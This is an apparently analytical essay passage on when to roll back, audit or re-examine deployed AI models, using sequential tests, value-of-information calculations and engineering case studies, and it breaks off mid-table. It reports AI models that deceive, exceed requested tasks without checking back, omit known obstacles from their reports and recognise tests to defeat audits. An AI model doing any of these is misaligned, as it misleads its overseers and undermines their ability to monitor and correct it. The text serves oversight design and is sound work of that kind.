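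Developers can often take a less disruptive step than a full rollback. Suppose a defect has probability p and would cause a loss of 50. If disabling the coding assistant's deletion tool causes a loss of 0.5 but prevents 80% of the loss from the defect, the expected loss with the tool disabled is 0.5 + 0.2 × 50 × p.

| Probability of a defect | Continue | Disable the tool | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
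| 1% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 4% | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 10 | 2.5 | 2 |

Disabling the tool has the lowest expected loss for any probability between 1.25% and 15%. A developer who can take this partial measure therefore acts at a lower probability, but needs a higher one to roll back fully. A partial measure can also cover only some users. Popov suggests that a carmaker could recall only the vehicles whose driving conditions put them over the safety limit, and an AI developer could disable a tool only for customers with the riskiest mix of tasks.

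A developer cannot fully roll back a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can keep a copy. If withdrawing the official version would prevent only a share v of the loss, the threshold for a rollback is C/(vL). With C = 2 and L = 50, the threshold is 40% for v = 0.1. For v below 0.04 it exceeds 100%, so a rollback would never be worthwhile.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't roll the model back, so it has to apply the strict threshold before release. Suppose that withholding a model means losing benefits worth 2, and that an uncorrected defect causes a loss of 50. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, monitoring might reveal the defect after a tenth of that loss, or 5, and a rollback would add another 2. A defect would then cause a loss of 7, and release would be worthwhile if the probability of a defect were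 below 2/7, or 29%. With published weights, a defect causes the full loss of 50, and the threshold is 2/50, or 4%. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason for postponing an open model in 2025: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

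Many developers would find a significance test more natural than estimating p. They would choose an acceptable failure rate and raise an alarm if, at that rate, a number of failures at least as high as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time. For a single check, this limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

Each monitoring check is another chance for random variation to cross the rollback threshold. If the developer tests each week's incidents separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Testing all the accumulated data each time helps somewhat, because successive tests share much of their data. For normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false alarm is then about 14% after five checks and 25% after twenty, but it still approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

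Checking less often is a poor solution. Popov points out that periodic safety reviews in other industries are typically a year or more apart, and that an operator who waits that long to act on early signs of trouble may allow accidents in the meantime. A developer therefore needs a test that permits constant checking.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald devised such a test for the American military during the Second World War. The developer picks two failure rates, an acceptable one, λ₀, and one that would call for action, λ₁. After k incidents in an exposure of T, the score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the record is at the higher rate than at the lower one. For Poisson counts,

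score = k × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) × T

Let λ₀ be 1 failure per million sessions and λ₁ be 5. Each incident adds ln 5, or 1.61, and each million sessions subtracts 4. The developer also chooses the chance α of accepting the higher rate when the lower one is true, here 0.01, and the chance β of the opposite error, here 0.10. Wald's boundaries are

upper = ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 90 = 4.50

lower = ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln 0.101 = −2.29

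If the score rises to 4.50, the developer accepts the higher rate and acts. If it falls to −2.29, the developer accepts the lower rate. The developer keeps monitoring while the score is between these two values.

| Incidents so far | Act if they all occur within | Accept the lower rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.57 million sessions |
| 1 | – | 0.98 million |
| 2 | – | 1.38 million |
| 3 | 0.08 million | 1.78 million |
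| 4 | 0.48 million | 2.18 million |
| 5 | 0.89 million | 2.58 million |

The upper boundary limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how often the developer checks the data. Any record that reaches the boundary is at least 90 times as probable at a rate of 5 per million as at 1 per million. If the true rate is 1 per million, the chance of ever reaching the boundary is therefore at most 1/90, or about 1%.

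Wald's test also saves time, taking about a million sessions on average if either of the two rates is true. A test with a fixed number of sessions would need about 2.1 million, with the developer acting on seven or more incidents, to have the same chances of error. Wald's test takes longer when the true rate is in between. At about 2.5 failures per million, the score tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the developer has roughly a one in three chance of acting.

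Missed and clustered failures complicate this test too. If monitoring detects only half of all failures, each million sessions subtracts 2 points from the score instead of 4. The score also counts every incident as independent, so five users copying the same published trick in one afternoon would add 8 points.

### Choosing the boundary from the costs

The error chances of 0.01 and 0.10 are conventional and may not suit the decision. Bayes' rule connects the score to the probability threshold for a rollback, since the posterior odds of the higher rate are the prior odds multiplied by e^score. Suppose the higher rate is the defect in the first example, with a threshold of 4%, and its prior probability is 1%. At a score of 4.50, the probability of a defect is already 48%, twelve times the level at which the developer should have acted.

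The probability rises from 1% to 4% when the record is only 4.1 times as probable at the higher rate, a score of 1.42. Two incidents within the first 450,000 sessions would be enough, or one within the first 48,000. By the same reasoning as before, a sound model could have up to a 24% chance of triggering such a rollback at some point. If the loss is 25 times the cost of a rollback, C, a developer should accept that chance of a false alarm. A developer who finds it intolerable has probably underestimated C.

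### A failure rate that changes midway

Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision, so it suits the first weeks after a release, but the failure rate may jump later. A developer who kept updating the score after the test ended would react slowly to the jump. After 10 million sessions at one failure per million, the score would be about −24. If the rate then rose to 5 per million, the score would climb by about 4 points per million sessions and would take another 7 million sessions to reach the boundary, during which the model would fail about 35 times.

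The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative, so a good record does not offset later failures. With the same boundary of 4.50, it detects the jump after about a million sessions and five failures on average. But if the rate stays at one per million, it raises a false alarm about once every 60 million sessions. For a product with a million sessions a day, that is one every two months, which is acceptable if an alarm prompts an investigation but too frequent if it triggers an automatic rollback. Raising the boundary by 2.3 makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer but delays detection by about 600,000 sessions.

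A third kind of test, called anytime-valid, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It uses Wald's score without the lower boundary. If the true rate equals the acceptable rate, the chance that the record ever becomes 100 times as probable under the alternative as under the acceptable rate is at most 1%. Raising an alarm when the score reaches ln 100, or 4.61, therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, no matter how long monitoring lasts or who decides when to stop. This is useful if outsiders can inspect the data whenever they choose.

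| Test | False alarms if the rate stays at 1 per million | Time to detect a jump to 5 per million after 10 million good sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | About 1% for the one decision | None, since the test has ended |
| CUSUM, boundary 4.50 | About one every 60 million sessions | About 1 million sessions |
| Anytime-valid, boundary 4.61 | At most a 1% chance ever | About 7 million sessions |

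All of these depend on the alternative rate the developer chose. If the true rate is 2 per million, a score designed for 5 falls by about 0.8 points per million sessions, so the developer will probably never notice that the rate is double the acceptable one. Averaging the probability ratios for several alternatives avoids this. With equal weight on rates of 2, 5 and 20, an anytime-valid test would detect a rate of 2 after about 15 million sessions, and a rate of 20 much sooner.

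Pan and colleagues recommend sequential change detection for AI systems because models, their tools and the documents they retrieve keep changing. They combine it with triggers for retesting. Retesting is a sensible response to a CUSUM alarm, which shows that something has probably changed but not what.

### When nobody can estimate the loss

Critics of the cost threshold object that L is unknown for the worst failures, and perhaps unbounded. If L is infinite, C/L is zero, and any chance of a defect justifies a rollback. But the older version also has some chance of causing the same catastrophe, so its expected loss is infinite too, and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

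An unknown but finite L is easier to handle. The developer can calculate the break-even loss, C/p, above which a rollback is worthwhile, and compare it with the plausible range of L. If C = 2 and the chance of a defect is 10%, the break-even loss is 20, so a developer who thinks L is between 50 and 5,000 can decide to roll back without a more precise estimate. If the chance of a defect is 1%, the break-even loss is 200, and the decision depends on where L falls in that range.

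At the upper end of that range, the threshold is 0.04%, and monitoring can seldom show that the probability of a defect is that low. In the earlier example, half of all serious defects were undetectable by monitoring, so the probability of a defect never fell below 5.3%, which is too high to meet even a 4% threshold.

Structural engineers deal with this problem by setting a maximum failure probability that applies regardless of cost. The European design standard for structures recommends a minimum reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which is a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. For buildings such as concert halls, where a collapse could kill many people, the minimum is 4.3, or about 9 in a million. Inspection planners can then choose the cheapest plan that meets the limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates offshore platforms, uses a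 similar scheme for individual workers. It regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Below that level, it requires operators to reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A developer could combine the two ideas by rolling back whenever the probability that the failure rate exceeds a fixed limit is above, say, 5%, and applying the cost threshold otherwise. Under this rule, the two posteriors with a mean of 0.75 lead to different decisions. A developer with a 24% probability that the rate exceeds one failure per million has to withdraw the model, while one with a 4% probability may continue. If the older version fails the same test, the developer has to withdraw the function altogether.

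Whoever sets a limit still has to judge L, how bad a failure would be, which is why the European standard is stricter for concert halls. The main advantage of a limit is that someone makes this judgement in advance. During an incident, the developer bears most of C and the public may bear most of L, so a developer who estimates both under pressure has a motive to underestimate L. The weakness is that engineers chose their limits after long experience with buildings, including ones that collapsed, and AI developers have no comparable experience with catastrophic failures.

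### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

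This sequence fits the cost rule well. The prompt change was an easy partial measure, available within hours, and it limited the harm during the slower rollback. C was small because the previous version was ready to use and the update was supposed to be subtle. L was growing quickly because, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The failure was also so common that two days of use gave ample evidence. OpenAI reported no numerical threshold or formal test, and neither would have saved much time for a change this obvious.

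OpenAI made its mistake before the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called that the wrong decision.

Users' approval is very weak evidence against flattery, because a flattering model would also win approval. The testers' unease was better evidence. Suppose the prior probability of a serious behavioural defect was 5%, and testers expressed doubts about 60% of defective updates and 15% of sound ones. Their doubts would raise the probability to 17%, well above a 4% threshold. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative signals, even when user tests look good.

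### Waymo's recall after one crash

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix while trying to pull over at low speed in an alley. The car was empty and nobody was hurt, according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*. Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 672 vehicles.

A single incident could not have triggered Wald's test, which needs at least three at the rates used above. But Waymo's engineers could examine the cause. Waymo told The Robot Report that the software had assigned the pole a low damage score and that the map lacked the hard edge of the road in that alley. Every car used the same software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, gives the estimated share of vehicles with the defect as 100%. Once engineers have found a defect,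 p is close to 1, and counting further incidents adds little. The operator then has to compare the consequences of keeping the software in use with those of rolling it back.

NHTSA (2024) recorded that Waymo had repaired all affected vehicles by 6 June, four days before the company filed its report. Waymo maintained that the recall did not affect its operations, so it repaired the fleet without grounding it. For the 16 days after the crash, the cost rule would have supported keeping the cars on the road, as long as the likely harm was a damaged car in an alley.

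Later defects had a larger L. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but sometimes moved off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had again updated all the affected vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Sixteen days of normal operation would be much harder to defend with either of these defects than with the pole defect.

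### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Aviation put such rules to a serious test after a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive telling crews how to recover, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so. Popov notes that the worldwide grounding lasted almost two years.

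In December 2018, between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a software fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which it took to be 4,800 aircraft over 45 years. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly in time. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later.

Spread evenly over all those aircraft-years, 15 crashes is a rate of 7 per 100,000 aircraft-years. The fleet was still small and flew about 110 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so this rate implies a slightly under 1% chance of a second crash in that period. That may help explain why a regulator who expected a fix within months chose not to ground the aircraft. A maximum failure probability would have favored grounding. At about 3,500 flight hours a year, the estimated rate is 2 crashes per 100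 million hours, about 20 times the limit of one in a billion per flight hour that designers must meet for a catastrophic failure condition. But regulators accept more risk for a short time during a repair, so this comparison alone does not settle whether the aircraft should have been grounded.

The larger problem was the assumption about the crews. The fleet had flown roughly 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash, so the record alone suggested a rate of about one crash per 150 aircraft-years. Suppose the FAA had been 90% confident in its estimate and allowed a 10% chance that the directive had made no difference. If it had made no difference, the chance of another crash in the next 110 aircraft-years was about 52%. The overall chance would have been about 6%, nearly all of it from doubt about the assumption. As with the forecasts for calculator hacking, the chance that the underlying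 model was wrong mattered far more than the estimate. After the second crash, confidence in the estimate would have fallen from 90% to about 12%.

### A model that OpenAI never released

In all three cases the evidence came from use. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It based this decision on internal testing instead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the requested task without checking back.

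Cancelling a release disrupts customers less than a rollback does, since none of them depend on the model yet. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. Cancelling it meant giving that up, but OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could continue to offer that model.

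OpenAI could also have released the model on its own servers and rolled it back if problems appeared. In the earlier example, being able to roll back raised the acceptable probability of a defect from 4% to 29%, but this assumed that monitoring would reveal the defect after a tenth of the loss had occurred. A model that misreports its own actions may conceal its failures, and if monitoring never reveals them, the acceptable probability returns to 4%. Deception is therefore a stronger reason to stop before release than an equally harmful failure that users would notice at once.

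None of the sequential tests can use evidence from before release, because there is no exposure to count. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the halt but noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the halt, but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

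By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, objects that GPT-6 Astra seemed badly aligned, and that alignment may have declined despite equal scores if newer models recognise tests more often. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could accept a slightly worse one each time without ever triggering a rollback, whereas a fixed maximum failure rate would eventually stop the decline.

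## When is more information worth its cost?

A developer who is unsure whether to roll back a model can pay to learn more first, for example by commissioning an audit. The value of information is the expected reduction in cost from learning something before deciding. To estimate it, the developer lists the results an audit might produce, works out the best response to each, and averages the costs. Statisticians call this pre-posterior analysis, because the developer considers the possible posteriors before any of the data exist. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Straub adapted it to structural engineering.

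### Perfect and imperfect information

Write c(a, x) for the cost of taking action a when the true state is x. Without further information, the developer picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

C₀ = minₐ E[c(a, X)]

Perfect information would reveal the true state before the developer chose. The developer could then pick the best action for each state, so the minimum moves inside the average:

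value of perfect information = C₀ − E[minₐ c(a, X)]

A real audit gives only a result z, which changes the probabilities of the states. The developer picks the best action for each possible result:

value of imperfect information = C₀ − Σ Pr(z) × minₐ E[c(a, X) | z]

The sum runs over all possible audit results. The value of the audit's information can't be negative, because the developer is free to ignore the audit, and it can't exceed the value of perfect information. An audit is worth buying if it costs less than the value of the information it provides.

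### An audit before a rollback

In the earlier example, a rollback cost $2 million and a defect would cause a loss of $50 million, so the threshold for a rollback was a 4% chance of a defect. Suppose the chance is 10%. Continuing would cost $5 million on average, so without an audit the developer should roll back for $2 million. With perfect information, the developer would roll back only in the 10% of cases with a defect, for an average cost of $0.2 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $1.8 million.

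Now suppose an audit detects 80% of defects and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models.

| Audit result | Probability | Chance of a defect given this result | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12.5% | 64% | Roll back | $2 million |
| Clean | 87.5% | 2.3% | Continue | $1.14 million |

The average cost is $1.25 million, so the audit is worth $0.75 million. All of that value comes from the clean result, which lets the developer keep a model it would otherwise have rolled back. After an alarm, the developer rolls back the model, as it would have done without the audit.

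If the audit detects only 50% of defects, a clean result lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to 5.5%. That is still above the 4% threshold for rolling back, so the developer would roll back whatever the audit found, and the audit is worth nothing. With the same rate of false alarms, an audit has no value until it detects about 64% of defects. Each percentage point of detection above that adds about $48,000. A model that recognises tests can therefore make an audit worthless. For example, if recognition prevents the failure in three out of eight audits, the detection probability falls from 80% to 50%.

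The value also depends on the starting probability. The next table gives it in millions of dollars, with 5% false alarms for both audits.

| Chance of a defect before the audit | Best action without an audit | Value of perfect information | Value if the audit detects 80% | Value if it detects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Continue | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | Continue | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 4% | Either | 1.92 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
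| 10% | Roll back | 1.80 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 20% | Roll back | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |

Information is worth most at the threshold, where the developer has no preference between the two actions. If the chance of a defect starts at 0.1%, even an alarm would raise it to only 1.6%, and the developer would still continue.

More options can give a weak audit some value. If the developer can also disable the deletion tool, as in the previous section, and the chance of a defect is 10%, then disabling the tool is the best action without an audit. Its expected cost is $1.5 million. The audit that detects only 50% of defects is now worth about $0.36 million, because the developer would roll back fully after an alarm but not after a clean result.

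Information about a failure rate is worth more when the posterior is wide. If a rollback breaks even at one failure per million sessions, developers with the posteriors Gamma(3, 4) and Gamma(30, 40) should both keep the model deployed, since both posterior means are 0.75 failures per million. But learning the true rate would be worth nearly 30 times as much to the developer with Gamma(3, 4), because the true rate is much more likely to be above the break-even point under that posterior.

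### What monitoring is worth for structures

Straub calculated the value of measuring the fatigue crack described earlier. Engineers can replace the part at the start or in years 5, 10 or 15, at a cost that falls over time from 80,000 to 16,000. The cost of a failure also falls, from 1.6 million in the first five years to 360,000 in the last five. Without measurements, the plan with the lowest expected cost, about 3,620, is never to replace the part.

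Perfect information would be worth 3,450, nearly all of that. One measurement in year 5, with a standard error of 1 mm, is worth about 1,443. Adding a measurement at the start raises the total only to about 1,636, so it is worth buying only if it costs less than about 190. The engineers would replace the part in only 1–2% of cases, so the measurement usually changes nothing, and its value comes from the few cases in which it prevents a very expensive failure.

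Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2021), in *Value of information from vibration-based structural health monitoring*, simulated the whole process for a two-span bridge over 50 years. Sensors recorded its vibrations, and software used one set of readings a year to estimate how far the bridge had deteriorated. Engineers could repair it once, when the estimated annual chance of failure passed a threshold. A failure cost €10 million. In one scenario, flowing water wore away the ground under the middle pier (scour). In the other, the two spans corroded. The upper limits in the table are the value of knowing the bridge's condition exactly.

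| Cost of a repair | Scour: value of monitoring | Scour: upper limit | Corrosion: value of monitoring | Corrosion: upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €32,843 | €35,013 | €0 | €132 |
| €100,000 | €42,270 | €42,717 | €1,458 | €2,871 |
| €10,000 | €4,815 | €4,918 | €108 | €497 |

If repairing corrosion costs €1 million, the sensors are worth nothing, because no reading in any of the 2,000 simulated histories would justify the repair. They are worth little if repairing scour costs €10,000, because engineers without sensors would repair the bridge in year 31 anyway. In the corrosion case, 24 sensors were worth €4,614 and 12 were worth €2,711 when the repair cost €35,000. The extra 12 are therefore worth buying only if they cost less than about €1,900 in total over the bridge's life.

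These figures probably overstate the sensors' value. Kamariotis and colleagues used the same bridge model to generate the readings and to interpret them, and a real bridge would not match the model so well. Some estimates are also imprecise. The €42,270 figure has a standard error of about 30% because few of the 1,000 simulated scour histories led to a different decision. Kamariotis and colleagues recommend calculating the upper limit first, since it takes much less computation and may be enough to show that a system is too expensive.

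Zou, Faber and colleagues (2021), in *Fatigue inspection and maintenance optimization*, looked for cases in which inspection adds nothing. They studied a welded joint on a ship with a 20-year life and one maintenance visit in year 10. With the cost of an inspection as the unit, a repair cost 10 and a failure 100. The expected lifetime costs were:

- 13.23 with no maintenance
- 10.78 if engineers repair the joint without inspecting it
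- 5.36 if they inspect it and repair any crack they find
- 3.51 if they also measure the crack and repair it only if it is larger than 2 mm

When a repair cost 40 instead of 10, looking for cracks without measuring them was worth nothing, because repairing every crack found would have cost more than leaving the joint alone. When a repair cost 10 but a failure cost 10,000, finding cracks was worth about 31, but measuring them added nothing because engineers should repair every crack they found. In *Bayesian maintenance decision optimisation based on computing the information value*, Zou, Banisoleiman and González (2021) also found cases where inspection has no value, and they advise engineers to check for this before adopting an inspection programme.

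In the first of these cases, inspecting the joint reduced the risk of failure as well as the cost of repairs. The expected failure cost was 0.83 when engineers repaired every joint and 0.57 when they repaired only joints with detectable cracks. A joint with no detectable crack after ten years has probably been deteriorating slowly, while a repaired joint starts again with a new, unknown flaw. An AI developer takes a similar risk by retraining a model as a precaution when an audit might have cleared it.

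### Human review, a better monitor or a targeted audit

More human review of flagged sessions mainly removes false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of defects but also raises an alarm for half of all models without defects. If the chance of a defect is 10%, a clean result lowers it only to 4.3%. That is still just above the threshold, so the monitor wouldn't change the developer's decision and is worth nothing. If reviewers cut false alarms to 5% without dismissing any real ones, the monitor is worth $0.75 million. Cutting false alarms further, to 1%, adds only $0.07 million, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 84% instead adds $0.19 million.

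Reviewers don't have to be very accurate to be useful. In *Visual inspection and bridge management*, Quirk, Matos and colleagues estimated the value of having inspectors rate bridges by eye, using records of 449 bridges on regional roads in County Cork, Ireland. They assumed that an inspector gives the correct rating, on a scale from 0 to 5, about 40% of the time and is usually one point off otherwise. They estimated that an inspection costing €500 was still worth €6,876 per bridge, compared with €17,633 for perfect information. The inspectors' error rates and the bridges' failure probabilities were assumptions, so the study doesn't establish how much Cork would save.

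Quirk and colleagues also varied the condition of the bridges. An inspection was worth €8,858 when ratings centred on 3, where the right repair was least obvious, but only €875 when they centred on 0 and €504 when they centred on 5. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should send reviewers to the features it is unsure about rather than those it already plans to keep or withdraw.

Human review of flags can't reveal a defect that never causes a flag. In an earlier example, the chance of a defect was still 5.3% after a long clean record because the defect might never cause a flag, so rolling back, which costs $2 million, is still the best action. The next table compares three ways to learn more, assuming the new monitor and the audit each have a 5% false alarm rate.

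| Option | Share of the remaining defects it detects | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| More review of the existing monitor's flags | 0% | $0 |
| A new monitor | 40% | $0.28 million |
| An audit aimed at the monitor's blind spots | 80% | $1.29 million |

A new monitor also needs time to collect data while the model stays in use. If a tenth of the loss from a defect occurs before the monitor detects it, the monitor's value for this decision falls to $0.18 million. But the developer can keep using the monitor for later decisions, whereas an audit describes the model only at the time it is done.

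The audit's advantage depends on the auditors knowing where to look. If they have only an even chance of examining the right part of the system, their detection probability falls from 80% to 40%, and the audit is worth no more than the monitor. The values of several options also can't simply be added. If the audit and the new monitor would find the same defects, buying both gives little more information than buying the audit alone.

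### The prior and the losses are uncertain

These calculations require a prior, a loss for each outcome and a list of possible actions. *Value of Information (VoI) in reliability and risk assessment* (Di Maio, Fauriat and Zio, 2021) lists all three among the remaining difficulties for engineers, who usually know more about their systems than AI developers do. Straub thinks the decisions are the hardest part to model, because engineers tend to collect information first and then decide what to do. Planning several inspections is even harder. In *Holistic Value of Information Computation Methods for Informed Structural Integrity Management*, Zou, Faber and colleagues consider three possible actions at each visit, so they have to compare 3ⁿ plans for n visits, or 243 plans for five visits.

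Straub replies that approximate costs are usually good enough. In the rollback example, if the chance of a defect is 10%, an audit that costs $100,000 and detects 80% of defects is worth buying for any loss between about $4.4 million and $82.5 million. The developer doesn't need to know where in that range the loss falls. Above $87.5 million, the audit is worth nothing, because even a clean result would not justify keeping the model. A large potential loss can therefore be a reason to act immediately rather than buy more information.

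A mistake about the audit itself is more dangerous. Suppose the developer believes the audit detects 80% of defects, but it detects only 50%. The developer will keep the model after a clean result, and the expected cost will be $2.69 million, compared with $2 million for rolling back without an audit. Information is guaranteed not to have negative value only if the developer interprets it correctly. A developer who relies on an audit to keep a model in use should therefore use a cautious estimate of the audit's detection probability.

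### The developer may not bear the loss

*A Value of Information-based assessment of strain-based thickness loss monitoring* (2025), a study of ship hulls, bases its cost functions on a limit for lost thickness that the decision-maker can set, so the calculation can reflect the decision-maker's attitude to risk. For an AI model, however, much of the harm may fall on people who have no say in the decision.

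Suppose the developer pays the full $2 million for a rollback but only $10 million of the $50 million loss. Its own threshold for rolling back is then a 20% chance of a defect, so at 10% it will keep the model. The audit that detects 80% of defects is worth $0.55 million to the developer, but it lowers society's expected cost from $5 million to $1.25 million, a saving of $3.75 million. If the audit cost $1 million, a developer considering only its own costs would refuse to buy it, even though society would save almost four times the price.

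If the developer bears only $3 million of the loss, its threshold rises to 67%. An alarm raises the chance of a defect to only 64%, so the developer would keep the model deployed even after an alarm. Making the developer pay for an audit would achieve nothing unless someone else could act on the result. Making it liable for more of the harm, or agreeing in advance which results will trigger a rollback, would give the audit some value.

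### Information that helps with other decisions

An audit that can't change one decision may still improve another, for example by revealing a flaw in the next model's training data or showing that a safeguard used in several products is unreliable.

An audit may also benefit other developers. Suppose five companies use the same safeguard, each faces the rollback decision above, and any defect would affect all of them. An audit that detects 80% of defects is worth $0.75 million to each company, or $3.75 million in total. If it costs $2 million, no company will buy it alone, but all five would gain by sharing the cost and the results. The total value would be lower if their products differed so much that a defect in one was only weak evidence of a defect in the others.

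This argument is easy to misuse, because almost any data might eventually be useful to somebody. A developer who wants to count such benefits should name the later decision, estimate how likely the audit is to change it, and include the saving in the calculation.

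## How often should a deployed model be re-examined?

An audit describes a model on the day of the audit. After that, attackers discover new tricks, customers find new uses and the developer changes the software, so a clean result gradually loses its value. Inspection planners can inspect at fixed intervals, inspect when the estimated probability of failure reaches a threshold, or follow an adaptive plan, which they revise after each result.

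The simplest approach is to re-examine a model at fixed intervals. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), internal auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years. The paper treats annual audits as an acceptable baseline for AI developers, but says the findings may be out of date months before the next audit. It recommends half-yearly or quarterly audits only for the areas of highest risk and after serious incidents, because each audit takes several weeks and a lot of staff time.

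Like most recent work on auditing AI, the paper compares these options qualitatively. Very little of that work uses the rate at which new defects arise to calculate how often to re-examine a model. Engineers have done such calculations for aircraft since 1975, when Yang and Trapp extended their fatigue model to find the best inspection frequency.

### Auditing when the estimate reaches a threshold

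In an earlier example, a clean audit left a 2.3% chance of a serious defect. Suppose that new defects arise with a probability of 1% a month and that monitoring does not reveal them. After t months, the chance that the model has a defect is

p(t) = 1 − (1 − 0.023) × 0.99^t

The developer in that example would roll back the model if p(t) rose above 4%, and an audit is also worth most at 4%. If the next audit is due when p(t) reaches that level, it will take place after about 1.8 months.

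Suppose that the second audit, which detects 80% of defects and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models, is also clean:

- defective, and the audit misses it: 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008
- sound, and the audit passes it: 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912

A clean audit lowers the chance of a defect from 4% to 0.008 / 0.920, or 0.9%, and it takes about 3.2 months to climb back to 4%. Every later clean audit has the same effect, so as long as nothing else changes, the threshold rule amounts to a fixed interval of about 3.2 months between audits.

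That interval depends on how fast new defects arise and how good the audit is. The table gives it in months.

| Share of defects the audit detects | New defects at 0.5% a month | 1% a month | 2% a month | 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 21% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Doubling the rate of new defects halves the interval between audits. The last row uses the detection probability from the earlier example of a model that often recognises tests and then behaves well. The developer would need to audit such a model every three weeks even if the rate of new defects were 1% a month, and would do better to improve the audit.

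Even a rapid, limited audit takes six to eight weeks, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. If the developer starts an audit when the chance of a defect is 4%, the chance will be about 5.5% when the result arrives seven weeks later. To get the second audit's result before the chance reaches 4%, the developer would have to start that audit about five days after the first one ended.

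An AI developer has to estimate the rate of new defects from its own audits. If it has followed twelve products for 25 months each and found three serious defects that were absent at first, the rate is about 1% per product per month. With only three defects, the true rate could easily be half or double that.

*Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) uses a related rule, which schedules the next inspection early enough to keep the chance of a failure before then below a limit. This rule suits a developer who worries more about the first serious failure than about a hidden defect.

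### Choosing the threshold

The 4% threshold is based on the cost of a rollback and does not include the cost of the audits. Straub and Faber choose a threshold by adding up the expected costs of inspections, repairs and failures over a structure's life. They fix the inspection technique and the repair rule, then vary the threshold on the annual failure rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. A stricter threshold means more inspections but fewer failures. As the threshold becomes stricter, the total cost falls and then rises, and the best threshold is where the total is lowest. If the law also limits the failure rate, they choose the cheapest threshold that meets the limit.

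The same calculation works for the AI example. Suppose an audit costs $100,000, an undetected defect does $5 million of harm a month, and the developer responds to every alarm with a $2 million rollback to a sound version. New defects still arise at 1% a month. The costs below are rounded monthly averages in thousands of dollars.

| Audit when the chance of a defect reaches | Months between clean audits | Audits | Rollbacks | Undetected defects | Total |
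|---|---|---|---|---|---|
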